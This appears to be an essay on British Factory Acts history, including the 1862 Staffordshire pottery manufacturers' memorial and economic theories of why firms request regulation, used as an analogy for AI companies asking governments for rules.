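# The British Factory Acts as a precedent for AI regulation: why employers sometimes ask for rules

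## The British Factory Acts and the question they raise about AI

The Factory Acts are the British statutes with which Parliament, from 1802 onwards, limited working hours, set minimum ages and regulated conditions, first in textile mills and later in most manufacturing. Doctors, clergymen, philanthropic politicians and the mill workers' own committees pressed for them, and many mill owners fought them. But some owners wanted them. Sir Robert Peel the elder, who brought in the first Act, owned cotton mills and staffed them with pauper children. Hutchins and Harrison (1911), in *A History of Factory Legislation*, report that he gave a rather naive reason for his bill: he knew of gross mismanagement in his own factories and had no time to put them right himself. About 1862 a group of pottery manufacturers sent the Home Secretary a memorial asking for limits on child labour in their own trade.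 (A memorial is a written statement of facts with a request, which a group presents to the government.)

In 1831 the Leeds surgeon Charles Turner Thackrah explained why a firm might ask for a law against something it profits from. By his account, mill hands once had an hour for dinner. Then one large manufacturer, pressed with orders, wanted his workers back five minutes early. Other mills copied him, and the five minutes became ten. Owners also found that people could eat breakfast while they worked. This made the goods cheaper, and every competing firm had to match the price. Thackrah thought that by then no single owner could let his workers go earlier without losing money, and he saw no remedy except an Act of Parliament.

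People are citing the Factory Acts again because AI companies, like some mill owners before them, are asking governments for rules. Whether the mills' history helps us understand those requests depends on what the Acts required, whom they covered and who enforced them.

### Children in the early mills

The first mills ran on water power, so their owners built them beside streams, often in valleys where few people lived. For workers they took parish apprentices, who were paupers from orphanages and workhouses. The owners housed, clothed and fed the apprentices but did not pay them. Carolyn Tuttle of Lake Forest College cites a conservative estimate that apprentices made up a third of the workers in country mills around 1784, and 80 to 90 per cent in some of them. Steam power let owners build mills in towns, near coal, where they could hire the children of poor families without lodging them.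 Owners came to prefer these so-called free children.

According to Tuttle's figures, children under 13 made up roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the workforce in cotton, wool, flax and silk mills in 1833, and older children and youths up to 18 made up roughly another 23 to 57 per cent. Many worked as piecers, who attended a spinner's machine and joined broken threads. An anonymous 1825 pamphlet, summarised by Hutchins and Harrison, put the customary working day in Manchester at fourteen hours, including meals. It said that on three or four days a week the piecers spent their meal breaks cleaning the machinery, snatching mouthfuls of food while dust and cotton fluff fell around them. The mill owner Robert Owen told a parliamentary committee that children commonly started work at five or six.

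The most obvious reason to hire children was that they were cheap. One witness, George Gould, said that a spinner who could get a child for a shilling or eighteen pence would hire that child before paying an older one three to seven shillings. Tuttle writes that managers also thought children obedient and unlikely to form unions, and that the new machines had reduced many jobs to a single simple step. Some historians add that small bodies and nimble fingers suited machines built low to the ground.

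Gould's remark points to a complication, which is that the person who hired a child was often another worker. In seventy Lancashire mills that a royal commission examined in 1833, adult operatives employed about half of the workers under eighteen. Some parents also lived on their children's wages. An owner who wanted shorter hours for children had to worry about his own spinners as well as his competitors.

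### The Acts from 1802 to 1878

Each Act protected particular people in particular trades, and Parliament never set out to regulate industry as a whole. As the Acts covered more people and trades, they also added legal terms. The 1833 Act set different limits on hours for a *child*, aged 9 to 12, and a *young person*, aged 13 to 17. The table gives the main limit in each of the principal Acts. Working hours exclude meals unless otherwise noted.

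| Act | Where it applied | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Cotton and woollen mills | Apprentices only: 12 hours a day and no night work |
| 1819 | Cotton mills | Nobody under 9; 12 hours a day for those under 16 |
| 1833 | Most powered textile mills, but not lace | Nobody under 9, except in silk; children 9 hours a day and 48 a week; young persons 12 a day and 69 a week |
| 1844 | Textile mills | Children 6½ hours a day, from the age of 8; women 12 hours, like young persons |
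| 1847 | Textile mills | Women and young persons 10 hours a day, in full force from May 1848 |
| 1850 | Textile mills | Women and young persons only between 6 and 6 or 7 and 7, with 1½ hours of that for meals; Saturday work to end at 2 p.m. |
| 1853 | Textile mills | Children only between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. |
| 1864 | Pottery, matches, percussion caps, cartridges, paper-staining, fustian-cutting | The existing factory limits |
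| 1867 | Other factories with 50 or more workers, and some named trades at any size | The existing factory limits, with exceptions for some trades |
| 1878 | Factories and workshops generally | One statute in place of the earlier ones; nobody under 10 |

The *Factory Act 1802* applied to any cotton or woollen mill with three or more apprentices or twenty or more other workers. It required all these mills to whitewash their rooms and let in fresh air, but it limited hours only for apprentices. Hutchins and Harrison regard it as more a poor law than a factory law, because the state had placed these children in the mills and felt responsible for them. Local magistrates were to appoint two visitors to inspect the mills in their area, normally a fellow magistrate and a clergyman. Mill owners who broke the rules faced a fine of £2 to £5. Some visitors did inspect mills, and found that owners were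 switching to children who were not apprentices, whose hours the Act did not limit. In some districts nobody seems to have known that the Act existed.

Owen's draft law set a minimum age of ten and a day of ten and a half hours for everyone under eighteen, covered all the larger textile mills, and provided for paid and qualified inspectors. The Act of 1819 fell short of the draft on every point and left enforcement with the magistrates, although that arrangement had failed for sixteen years. Parliament amended the law in 1825 and again in 1831, when it extended the twelve-hour day to everyone under eighteen in cotton mills, but it still paid nobody to enforce the law. Outsiders had no right to enter a mill, so a prosecution needed a worker to inform, and a worker who did so could not find another job in the district.

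The UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1833* was the first Factory Act with officials to enforce it. In the Act, Parliament conceded that mills had evaded the earlier laws, partly because no officers had the specific duty of enforcing them. It created four inspectors, who could enter any working mill by day or night, question anyone there under oath and make rules that bound the owners. These inspectors and the assistants who joined them made up the *factory inspectorate*. The limit on children's hours applied to those under 11 after six months and to all those under 13 after thirty months. A child also had to bring the mill a weekly voucher from a schoolmaster, showing that the child had attended school for two hours on each of six days, though Parliament provided no money for schools.

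The *Factories Act 1844* took away the inspectors' power to make their own rules and to sit as magistrates, and gave them a central office in London. Ordinary schools opened for about three hours in the morning and two or three in the afternoon, so a child who worked eight hours in the mill could hardly attend one. The Act therefore introduced the *half-time system*, under which a factory child worked about half the day and went to school for part of the rest. UK Parliament's official history, *Later factory legislation*, puts the schooling at three hours a day. As a concession, the Act let mills employ children from the age of eight instead of nine.

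The Ten Hours Act of 1847, the best known of the Factory Acts, hardly worked at first. It cut the hours a woman or young person could work but left the legal working day running from 5.30 in the morning to 8.30 at night. Under the relay system, an owner could send people in and out in staggered turns across those fifteen hours, which kept his machines going and left inspectors unable to prove how long any one person had worked. In 1850 the Court of Exchequer ruled that the wording of the law allowed this.

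Parliament responded the same year by limiting the permitted hours to a twelve-hour span. This allowed ten and a half hours of work on a weekday, about two hours more a week than the 1847 Act had promised. Lord Ashley, the reformers' leader in Parliament, accepted the longer hours because an inspector could now check the limit by looking at a clock. Some of his allies called him a traitor. The new span did not cover children, and inspectors soon counted 257 mills where 3,742 children stayed on to help the men after the women and young persons had gone home. The Act of 1853 extended the span to children. None of the Acts from 1819 on set hours for grown men, though both sides understood that a mill could not run for long without the women and children.

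Outside spinning and weaving, the law spread trade by trade. It reached print works, bleach and dye works and lace factories between 1845 and 1861. The six trades of the 1864 Act followed, after a new commission had found children of six, seven and eight at work in the potteries. The 1867 Act named trades that it covered regardless of the size of the workplace, including iron and steel, glass, paper, tobacco and printing. A companion law of the same year covered smaller workshops. Parliament left its enforcement to local sanitary authorities, who largely failed to inspect, and in 1871 gave the job to the factory inspectors. The 1878 Act then combined the existing statutes into one.

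### Asking for rules, accepting them and obeying them

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have asked governments for regulation and have also made voluntary commitments. A public authority can enforce binding regulation with penalties whether or not a company agrees to it, while a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment without legal penalty. For example, a company that promised to test each new model for dangerous abilities before release could rewrite that promise if a competitor pulled ahead. If a statute required the same tests, the company would have to persuade a legislature to change the law or risk a penalty.

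Owen's mill shows the same difference. He stopped employing children under ten and cut the working day from fourteen hours to twelve, including meals. No law required this, and nothing obliged his competitors to follow. When he called Glasgow's textile manufacturers together, they cheered his proposal to petition against the cotton duties but rejected outright his proposal to seek shorter hours.

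That meeting bears on whether firms ask for rules at all, and how many do. Petitions, speeches and testimony can answer those questions, but the answers are easy to over-interpret because a firm risks little by asking for rules before anyone has drafted the law.

Firms that ask for rules may not accept the rules that result. In 1833 some manufacturers urged the royal commission to recommend inspectors. The commissioners observed, a little cynically, that the idea came chiefly from owners who wanted other mills' hours cut to the level of their own. These manufacturers wanted inspectors who lived locally and had sole jurisdiction over complaints. The commission thought that too expensive and proposed travelling inspectors instead, so the owners got inspection in a form they had not chosen. Whether AI companies accept specific rules can be judged by whether they support a bill once its text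 is written, which amendments they seek, and how much they spend trying to defeat it.

A firm that accepts a law may still break it. Most manufacturers submitted at first to the fixed working day of the 1850s, but inspectors were soon complaining of "nibbling", in which a mill started a few minutes before six in the morning, stopped a few minutes after six in the evening, and shortened the meal breaks at both ends. An unscrupulous owner could gain an extra month's work a year this way. Public statements by a cotton mill or an AI laboratory would not reveal such violations, so someone with a right of entry has to inspect the site.

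## Why a company would ask for a law that limits it

Thackrah's story of the shrinking dinner hour describes a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain if all held back, but each gains by not doing so. A mill owner in that position can sincerely want a law against something he does every day. Firms also have other reasons to ask for regulation, some much less flattering.

### Mill and Marx on why agreement is not enough

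The philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill set out the general argument in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He agreed that governments should generally leave people alone because people are better judges of their own interests, but he listed exceptions. One is when people know what they want but can get it only by acting together, and can't rely on one another to do so without a law.

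Mill's example was a cut in the factory day from ten hours to nine. Even if workers would earn as much for nine hours as they had for ten, and all wanted the change, Mill thought it would not happen by itself. A man who refused the tenth hour while others worked it would lose either his job or a tenth of his wages. If the workers agreed to stop at nine, each could gain by breaking the agreement, because he would earn the old ten hours' pay for nine hours and another hour's pay on top. The more people kept to the agreement, the more a man gained by leaving it. Mill did not mind a few people choosing to work longer, but he worried that so many would do it that the rest would have to follow, until everyone was back at ten hours for the old wage. The workers might therefore reasonably consent to a law that enforced their agreement with a penalty.

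Mill did not recommend a nine-hour law. He considered it a question of fact whether wages would hold up and whether the goods would still sell. He also did not need this argument to justify protecting children. Children could not judge for themselves and some parents abused their power, so freedom of contract for a child was "but another word for freedom of coercion". Parliament could therefore have a quite different reason for passing a Factory Act than a mill owner had for requesting one.

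Karl Marx made a similar argument in *Capital Volume One*. He argued that manufacturers wore workers out, even though replacing those who died young cost money, because they could usually draw on a surplus of people from the countryside and from Ireland, and each hoped that any eventual crash would ruin his neighbour first. He blamed long hours on competition rather than the bad character of particular owners. Competition, he wrote, acted as "external coercive laws having power over every individual capitalist", and he cited the pottery manufacturers' memorial as evidence. However, he gave such requests little credit for the Acts. In his account, Parliament shortened the day because workers had fought for it for half a century, and employers chiefly wanted any limit to bind all of them equally.

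*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes competition between AI companies in the same terms. It quotes a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues, which called the race to the bottom on safety a collective-action problem in which all developers would be better off cooperating, but each believes defecting is in its interest. The 2025 paper suggests that the companies could escape the race by working together. A small example shows why that is hard.

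### Two firms and one working day

Two firms, A and B, sell the same cloth. Each chooses short or long working hours, and the table shows what each then earns per month, in arbitrary units of money.

| | B works short hours | B works long hours |
|---|---|---|
| **A works short hours** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 13 |
| **A works long hours** | A earns 13, B earns 4 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

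If firm B keeps short hours, firm A earns 10 a month by doing the same and 13 by working long hours. If B works long hours, A earns 4 with short hours and 8 with long hours. A therefore earns more by working long hours whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both firms work long hours and earn 8, although each would earn 10 if both kept short hours. An enforced law limiting both to short hours would raise each firm's earnings by 2 a month, so each could honestly ask for that law while still working its own employees long hours.

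The firms could privately agree to shorter hours instead, but a promise would not change the payoffs. Two firms that compete month after month might still keep the agreement, because a firm that gains 3 by cheating loses 2 in every later month if its rival goes back to long hours in response. This would be much harder for hundreds of mills spread over several counties, because an owner could not easily see who had started work early and could not punish one offender without hurting everybody else.

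Marx describes how, when the price of raw cotton rose, manufacturers in the cotton town of Blackburn agreed to run their mills for shorter hours until about the end of November 1871. The wealthier firms, which both spun and wove, used the reduced output to expand their business at the expense of the small employers. The small employers then urged their workers to agitate for a nine-hour day and promised money towards the campaign. These employers would not have appeared on a list of petitioners, because the public demand would have come from the workers.

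### How large a fine has to be

A law changes the firms' choice only if breaking it costs them money. Let *F* be the fine and *p* the probability that an inspector detects a breach in a given month. A firm that works long hours loses an average of *pF* a month in fines. If its rival complies, the firm earns 10 by complying and 13 − *pF* by breaking the law, so it complies when *pF* is more than 3. If its rival breaks the law, the firm earns 4 by complying and 8 − *pF* by breaking it, so it complies only when *pF* is more than 4.

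When *pF* is above 4, each firm obeys the law no matter what it expects the other to do. Between 3 and 4, a firm obeys only if it expects its rival to obey. At 3.5, for example, neither firm gains by changing its behavior alone, whether both are obeying or both are cheating. Below 3, both firms break the law and earn 8 − *pF*, which is less than they would earn with no law. A firm that wants a way out of the race should therefore want effective inspectors as well as a statute. It would do better still if the inspectors visited only its rival, since it could then earn 13.

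In this example, a firm gains more from working long hours when its rival does too (4, against 3 when the rival stops early), because a firm that stops early alone does so badly. Mill supposed the opposite, that the temptation to break the rule grew as more people kept it. If he was right, a moderate fine would leave some firms obeying and others cheating, and the firms that obeyed would have a lasting grievance.

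When detection is rare, the fine has to be very large. If inspectors catch one breach in ten, *F* must exceed 30 to keep a firm compliant when its rival complies, and 40 when its rival does not. Even the lower figure is more than twice what the offender earns in its best month. A fine that size won't deter a firm that has too little money to pay it, which lawyers call judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence of that problem among the major AI developers, so for them deterrence is more likely to fail because the chance of detection, *p*, is too low or because the legislature sets too small a fine.

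Some mill owners seem to have made this calculation. The factory inspectors whom Marx quotes reported that owners counted on the chance of escaping detection, and could see from the small penalties others had paid that they would still profit if caught. One "highly respectable" owner said that ten minutes of overtime a day would earn him a thousand a year. Some manufacturers who had obeyed the 1833 Act sent Parliament memorials complaining of competitors who had not. They were asking for stricter enforcement of the existing law, which would raise *p*.

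### Rules that cost a rival more

Both firms gain from the law in that example, but a firm may also ask for a law because it will hurt its rivals. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, the economists Salop and Scheffman (1983) compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out competitors. Predatory pricing costs the firm money immediately, while any reward is delayed and uncertain. If the firm can raise its rivals' costs instead, they cut their output, the price rises, and the firm earns the higher price even if no rival closes. Government regulation is one way to raise those costs. Salop and Scheffman observe that a mandatory product standard might shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

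Suppose that a rule raises firm C's costs by 1 a month and firm D's by 4, perhaps because C has newer machines. Both produce a little less, the price rises, and the higher price brings each of them 2. C ends up 1 better off and D 2 worse off, so C will support the rule even though it limits C, and D will oppose it. Salop and Scheffman's condition for a firm like C to gain is that the price it can charge at its current output rises by more than its average cost does. This condition is easier to meet when customers have few alternatives. If buyers would stop buying at the smallest price increase, C could not recover even its cost of 1.

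If higher prices brought each firm 5 instead of 2, C would gain 4 and D would gain 1, so the whole trade could ask for the rule at its customers' expense. Salop and Scheffman also recognize that a cost increase that falls equally on all the firms in an industry can sometimes raise all their profits when newcomers cannot easily enter. Unanimous support from an industry is therefore weak evidence that the firms are trying to escape a harmful race, since they may simply want to charge more.

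The economist Howard Marvel has argued that the 1833 Act favoured steam-powered mills over water-powered ones. Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, applies similar reasoning to climate policy, where a growing number of firms lobby for carbon limits that will raise their own production costs. The limits cost some firms more than others, and so shift market share towards those that expect to adjust cheaply.

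Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, went further and argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, and the regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He listed four things that an industry may want from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors, measures against substitute products or in favour of complementary ones, and help in fixing prices. Established firms often prefer control of entry to cash, because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer it attracted. He also described how American railways used state weight limits against lorries, their new competitors. Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

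Stigler thought an industry could win favorable rules in a democracy because most voters have little reason to study a rule that costs each of them a small sum, while the firms concerned have a strong reason to. But he did not think firms got all they wanted, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, official procedure is slow and expensive, and outsiders get a say in the industry's affairs.

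Stigler's account is now closely associated with regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to regulate. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, accept that he changed how scholars think about regulation, but they doubt that he showed capture to be a general rule. Businesses often fight costly regulation and lose, as many did over American environmental law. Stigler also found that states with longer rail hauls allowed heavier lorries, and took this to mean that the railways there had less to fear from road competition. But those states may simply have had fewer people, so that trains travelled further and heavy lorries endangered fewer road users. Carrigan and Coglianese add that a rule can serve both an industry and the public. The rule in the example above is therefore not bad just because C profits from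 it.

Writers on AI disagree about how serious a risk regulatory capture is. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers AI especially prone to it because the technology changes quickly, the companies know far more than their regulators, and a few of them control most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also opposes a centralised AI regulator, but says that in recent decades technology firms have rarely lobbied for new rules to keep competitors out, and have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. That record counts somewhat against the cynical view that AI companies ask for regulation to keep competitors out, but they are now asking for new rules on their own products, which the record suggests is unusual.

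### Bootleggers and Baptists

In the example with C and D, D stands to lose 2 and C to gain only 1, so D can afford to spend more on the fight, and C needs allies. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains where firms like C find them. Yandle had joined a US government office that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He was surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid he would get rid of those rules.

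His title comes from American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they closed their legal competitors. Politicians could please both groups with one vote, and regulators liked a law that was simple to administer. In the factory movement, Lord Ashley and the clergymen would be the Baptists. A mill owner who expected to profit from a limit on hours would be a bootlegger, and might find it convenient to let Ashley and the clergymen make the public case.

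Yandle's later article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, stressed that bootleggers care about the details of a rule. They want to restrict Sunday sales by legal shops, but would not benefit from a ban on Sunday drinking. His best example is the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which required all new coal-fired power stations to have scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the requirement. So did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because new power stations could not avoid the expense of a scrubber by buying cleaner coal from the west. Rules that are stricter for new plants than for existing ones similarly protect firms already in business.

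A firm can also profit from a rule without openly campaigning for it. In the early 1990s American courts and regulators closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices rose sharply, and its quarterly earnings rose 81 per cent from a year earlier, to $86.6 million. According to Yandle, the "bootleggers" who profit from a rule can leave the "Baptists" who believe in it to watch for violations, so a firm's silence about enforcement is hard to interpret.

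### Heading off a worse law, and other motives

A firm may ask for a law it dislikes because it expects something worse. Suppose that having no law is worth 10 to a firm, a mild law 8 and a strict law 5. If the firm blocks the mild law, it keeps its 10 unless a strict one follows. If it thinks the chance of a strict law is more than 40 per cent, it does better on average by asking for the mild one. The firm then wants the mild law to pass, though it would be glad to see it repealed if the threat of a strict law went away.

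Broockman (2012), in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, found this pattern behind the 1965 passage of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. Some business groups look like supporters in the public record. A representative of the National Association of Manufacturers, for example, said that industry could strongly support one major part of the programme. But Broockman examined the groups' own papers, recordings of President Johnson's telephone calls and minutes of closed committee sessions, and found that the leading business groups and their allies in Congress opposed Medicare. When it began to look inevitable, they promoted more limited schemes to keep it small.

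Firms that work under several sets of rules may ask for a single set. At the height of the dispute over relays, when magistrates were giving contradictory rulings, some mill owners complained that one law held in Yorkshire and another in Lancashire. Marx also reports the complaint that an owner in a large town could get round the law by moving workers between factories, while an owner in the country could not find the extra people. In a federal country, firms can ask for preemption, in which a national law displaces state laws on the same matter. The national law may be stricter or weaker than the laws it displaces, so we can't infer from a request for uniformity how much protection the firm is willing to accept.

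Reputation gives firms two reasons to ask for a law. One firm may want to look more responsible than its competitors, and the request alone may be enough to achieve that. But firms in the same industry also share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that "an 'AI Three Mile Island' could devastate the entire sector", referring to the 1979 accident at a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A careful company has a selfish reason to want a law that binds careless ones, since it will share the blame for their accidents. This is another collective-action problem, because each company pays for its own precautions while the others get part of the benefit.

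Finally, some owners are sincerely troubled by the long hours they impose. In the two-firm example, this has the same effect as an expected fine. If working children late troubles an owner as much as losing 2 a month would, he will still do it, because 2 is less than 3, but he will want the law more than an indifferent owner does. If it troubles him more than losing 4 a month would, he will stop early whatever his competitors do, as Robert Owen did. So when a firm says that it would like to stop but cannot afford to, carrying on puts an upper limit on how much it cares but does not prove that it is lying.

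### Telling the motives apart

The table shows what to expect from each motive. These are tendencies, and a firm can have several motives at once.

| Motive | Who asks | What they ask for | How they respond to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaping a race | Firms of many kinds, often jointly, including some that follow the practice themselves | The same limit for every competitor, from the same date | Want every firm inspected; report rivals' breaches; may cheat if inspection is weak |
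| Raising rivals' costs | Firms that can comply cheaply, while firms that cannot comply cheaply object | Details that suit their own plant; lighter duties for existing firms | Want strictness towards rivals; resist changes that would make compliance cheaper for them |
| Heading off a stricter law | Firms that opposed regulation until a strict bill looked likely | A milder or narrower version, or a delay | Prefer a weak enforcer; lose interest once the threat has passed |
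| Replacing many rules with one | Firms that operate under several authorities | One rule that displaces the others | Accept a single enforcer; object when local authorities add demands |
| Reputation | Prominent firms, especially after an accident or scandal | Broad principles, or a standard they already meet | Welcome action against careless firms; dislike publicity about their own failures |
| Sincere concern | Owners who have often begun to change their own practice | Limits that cost them something too | Accept inspection of their own sites, even when it is inconvenient |

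A request for a law is not enough to establish an employer's motive, because it is consistent with several. Suppose a mill owner asks Parliament for a ten-hour day in every mill, with inspectors to enforce it. He may want to stop competing on long hours, or he may have modern machinery and expect the limit to ruin his older competitors. He may have heard that an eight-hour bill is coming and hope to prevent it, or he may pity the children. He could write the same petition in each case. An AI company's statement that it wants regulation is hard to interpret for the same reason.

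*Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson, 2002) explains why it is hard to tell what a firm really wants, even when the historical record is good. By the time a legislature votes, it is usually choosing between a few similar proposals, and a firm's position on them reflects what it thinks it can get. The firm may have had its greatest influence earlier, by keeping other proposals from being considered. The preference it states may be what Hacker and Pierson call "strategic", meaning adjusted to circumstances, and so a poor guide to what it would choose freely.

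The political scientist Peter Swenson replied that employers had backed some welfare laws in private letters and meetings too, where they had less reason to pretend. Broockman proposes using that kind of evidence to compare what the same firm says at different times and to different audiences. If it supports a law only in public, or only after the law has become likely, it would probably prefer to have no law. That test can mislead, because firms do change their minds. Vormedal and Meckling's *How foes become allies* (2023) offers a theory of how businesses move from opposing climate regulation to supporting it over several rounds of policymaking.

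A company's response to a change in a bill can reveal more about why it supports the bill than anything it says. Suppose an amendment would cut D's cost of complying from 4 to 1 and protect workers just as well. A firm that supports the bill to escape a race has no reason to object. C does have a reason, because D would then keep up its output and the price would hardly rise. If C lobbies against the amendment, that is strong evidence that it wanted the rule because it would reduce D's output and raise the price.

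An employer's motives are hard to infer from good conduct before a law passes. Robert Owen had already shortened his workers' hours, so a law that set the same limit for everyone would have cost him almost nothing and his competitors a great deal. An owner who acts early out of conviction therefore also stands to profit from the law he believes in.

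## The Staffordshire pottery manufacturers who petitioned for limits on child labour

In the early 1860s north Staffordshire had about 180 earthenware and china factories. A short local history, *Scriven's Report on Child Labour in the pottery industry in 1840*, puts their workforce in 1862 at 30,000, including 6,500 young persons and 4,500 children under 13. None of the Factory Acts covered the potteries, so an eight-year-old could legally work there for fourteen hours a day.

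Twenty-six of these employers signed the memorial, which Marx attributed to competition. Other records only partly support his explanation. The manufacturers also had trouble controlling their workmen, and once the government had drafted a law, members of Parliament who spoke for the trade tried to remove the half-time system from it.

### The children's work

Potters, rather than the pottery's owner, often hired the boys who worked as their helpers. Some boys turned the jigger, an appliance that drove the potter's wheel. Others were mould-runners, who carried each mould, with the soft clay on it, to a heated drying room called the stove and brought back the empty moulds. In September 1863 the magazine Once a Week described the stoves as rooms about thirteen feet square and eight or nine feet high. Edward Greenhow, a doctor, had measured temperatures of 120, 130 and 148 degrees Fahrenheit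 in three of them. Lord Shaftesbury, formerly Lord Ashley, quoted those readings in the House of Lords that July, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. If a factory had too few moulds, the boys had to go in more often and the stove had to be hotter to dry the clay in time.

Hutchins and Harrison give the usual hours as 6.30 a.m. to 6.30 p.m., often extended to 8 or 9 p.m. when orders were pressing. Many potters drank or idled through the first days of the week and caught up at the end. Their boys hung about on Monday and Tuesday and then worked late, sometimes all through Friday night. Jigger-turners and mould-runners averaged 3s. to 3s. 6d. a week, and boys of nine to eleven got 1s. 6d. to 2s. 6d. A boy earned the same whether he worked twelve hours a day or sixteen, so a potter paid nothing extra to keep him late.

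Lead was a separate danger. Dippers coated the ware in a glaze that contained a lot of lead, and few worked for many years without colic or paralysis. Boys of fourteen or fifteen took the wet ware from the dippers, and a government inspector found that nearly all of these boys had felt the effects of the lead, some seriously.

According to Hansard, Henry Bruce, the minister in charge of the later bill, gave the Commons death rates from chest disease. Among men aged 25 to 45, the rate was 584 per 100,000 in Stoke-upon-Trent, compared with 512 in England and Wales. Between 45 and 55 it was 1,309 against 692, and between 55 and 65 it was 1,787 against 995. The widening gap would fit slow damage from clay and flint dust, but it may also reflect earlier working conditions, since men of sixty had started work in the 1810s.

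Steam already turned the jiggers in some factories in Glasgow and Newcastle. Once a Week listed the reasons people in Staffordshire gave for not using it. The men said they would leave at once if steam took the bread out of their children's mouths. The smaller manufacturers said they could not afford the machinery, and the larger ones said their workrooms had no convenient place for the shafts.

### What the 26 firms asked for

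The signatories included Minton and Wedgwood, two of the best-known names in the trade. They told the Home Secretary that children often started work before the age of ten, and that this stunted their growth, left them ignorant and made many of them prone to consumption or a twisted spine. They had considered an agreement among themselves but did not believe it could work, because "a portion only of the employers" would consent to it. They concluded, in words that Marx quotes, that "some legislative enactment is wanted".

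Marx's explanation, competition, is plausible, but the sentences he quotes do not mention prices or rivals. The manufacturers also had difficulty controlling the men in their own works. The commissioners who investigated the trade wrote, in a passage that Bruce quoted, that the manufacturers universally lamented the men's irregular hours but could not correct them without risking "tumult". The processes depended on one another, so if one group of men walked out, the rest had nothing to do. Once a Week likewise reported that the 26 firms could not control the men on whom the children depended without the Factory Act.

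These two explanations fit together. If Wedgwood had banned boys under ten from its works, a potter who relied on an eight-year-old could have moved to a factory without such a rule. He could have done the same if only some of the firms had agreed on a ban, but not if a law had covered the whole trade. On this account the firms were competing for customers and also for skilled workmen, who wanted the boys.

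The 26 signatories amounted to about one for every seven of the 180 factories, and possibly a slightly larger share of the firms, since one firm could own more than one factory. *Once a Week* called them principal firms and Marx described their potteries as extensive, so they probably employed more than a seventh of the workers. The average factory had about 167 workers. If the signatories averaged 500, which is only a guess, they would have employed more than two-fifths of the workforce. But most owners had not signed, and the signatories expected some to refuse.

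### When they asked, and whether they were the first

Marx dates the memorial to the beginning of 1863, which is probably too late. The commissioners printed it without a date in their First Report, and Hutchins and Harrison put it "apparently in 1862". According to Bruce, the signatories urged the government to appoint a commission to look into the evils they described. The government appointed the Children's Employment Commission in 1862, and according to Hansard, the Home Secretary told the Commons on 11 June 1863 that he had received its First Report two days earlier. The commission's investigators must have been well into their work on the potteries by the start of 1863, and the manufacturers would hardly have asked for an inquiry they already had. Marx may have used the year of the report.

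If the memorial dates from 1862, Shaftesbury had already called for an inquiry that would include the potteries when the manufacturers asked for one into their own trade. According to Hansard, he asked the Lords on 5 August 1861 for an inquiry into the employment of children in every trade that the law did not yet regulate. He later explained that the inquiry he had obtained in 1840 had become out of date. For that inquiry, Samuel Scriven had visited 173 potteries in the winter of 1840–41 and described the jigger-turners and mould-runners as pale, weak and diminutive, but the Acts that followed left the potteries out.

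Bruce told the Commons that this was "perhaps the first instance" of masters themselves starting a campaign to protect workers from excessive hours. Charles Adderley, a Staffordshire member, said without qualification that the potters were the first manufacturers to seek such a law for their own trade. Both men had a reason to praise them, since Bruce was using the memorial as the best argument for his bill and the manufacturers were Adderley's constituents.

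Individual mill owners had asked for factory laws before, beginning with Peel in 1802. The bleaching trade offers a closer comparison. In 1857 a master bleacher told a Commons committee that he worked late only because others did. He thought the more respectable masters would agree to shorter hours, but the smaller ones worked night and day and joked that they were getting double use of their premises for a single rent. The committee's chairman drafted a report saying that improvement would be neither general nor lasting without a law. His colleagues rejected it and "earnestly" recommended that bleachers cut their hours voluntarily. Parliament passed a law three years later, after further agitation. In the lace trade, according to Hansard, the Duke of Newcastle told the Lords on 1 August 1861 that masters and workmen had agreed on the original clauses of the bill before them, and denied that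 the masters opposed it.

Other employers had wanted a law, and had argued that voluntary restraint would fail, before the potters did. The bleachers gave evidence to an inquiry that others had set up, and the lace masters negotiated over a bill. Staffordshire may have been the first case in which a group of leading firms wrote to the government together, about children in their own factories, before anyone had drafted a law for their trade. Bruce's cautious version is defensible, but Adderley went on to say that the manufacturers had "initiated the legislation", which gives them credit that belongs to Shaftesbury.

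### From the inquiry to a bill

The First Report recorded that Francis Longe, the assistant commissioner for the potteries, examined 243 children there and found that 117 could not read. According to Penny Newsman's July 1863 article *Children's Employment Commission*, the report's proposals for the trade included better ventilation, an end to overtime, a gradual introduction of the half-time system, and a certificate of education at 13. The commissioners also wanted a medical inspector for two years, who could enter any pottery and serve notice of defects that threatened the children's health. If the owner did not agree in writing within fourteen days to fix a defect, the matter would go to arbitration.

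Bruce told the Commons on 16 July 1863 (Hansard) that ministers had no present intention of bringing pottery children under the Factory Act and would consider the matter over the recess. The bill he introduced the following March covered the potteries and five other employments, which together employed 17,000 to 18,000 children and young persons, most of them in the potteries.

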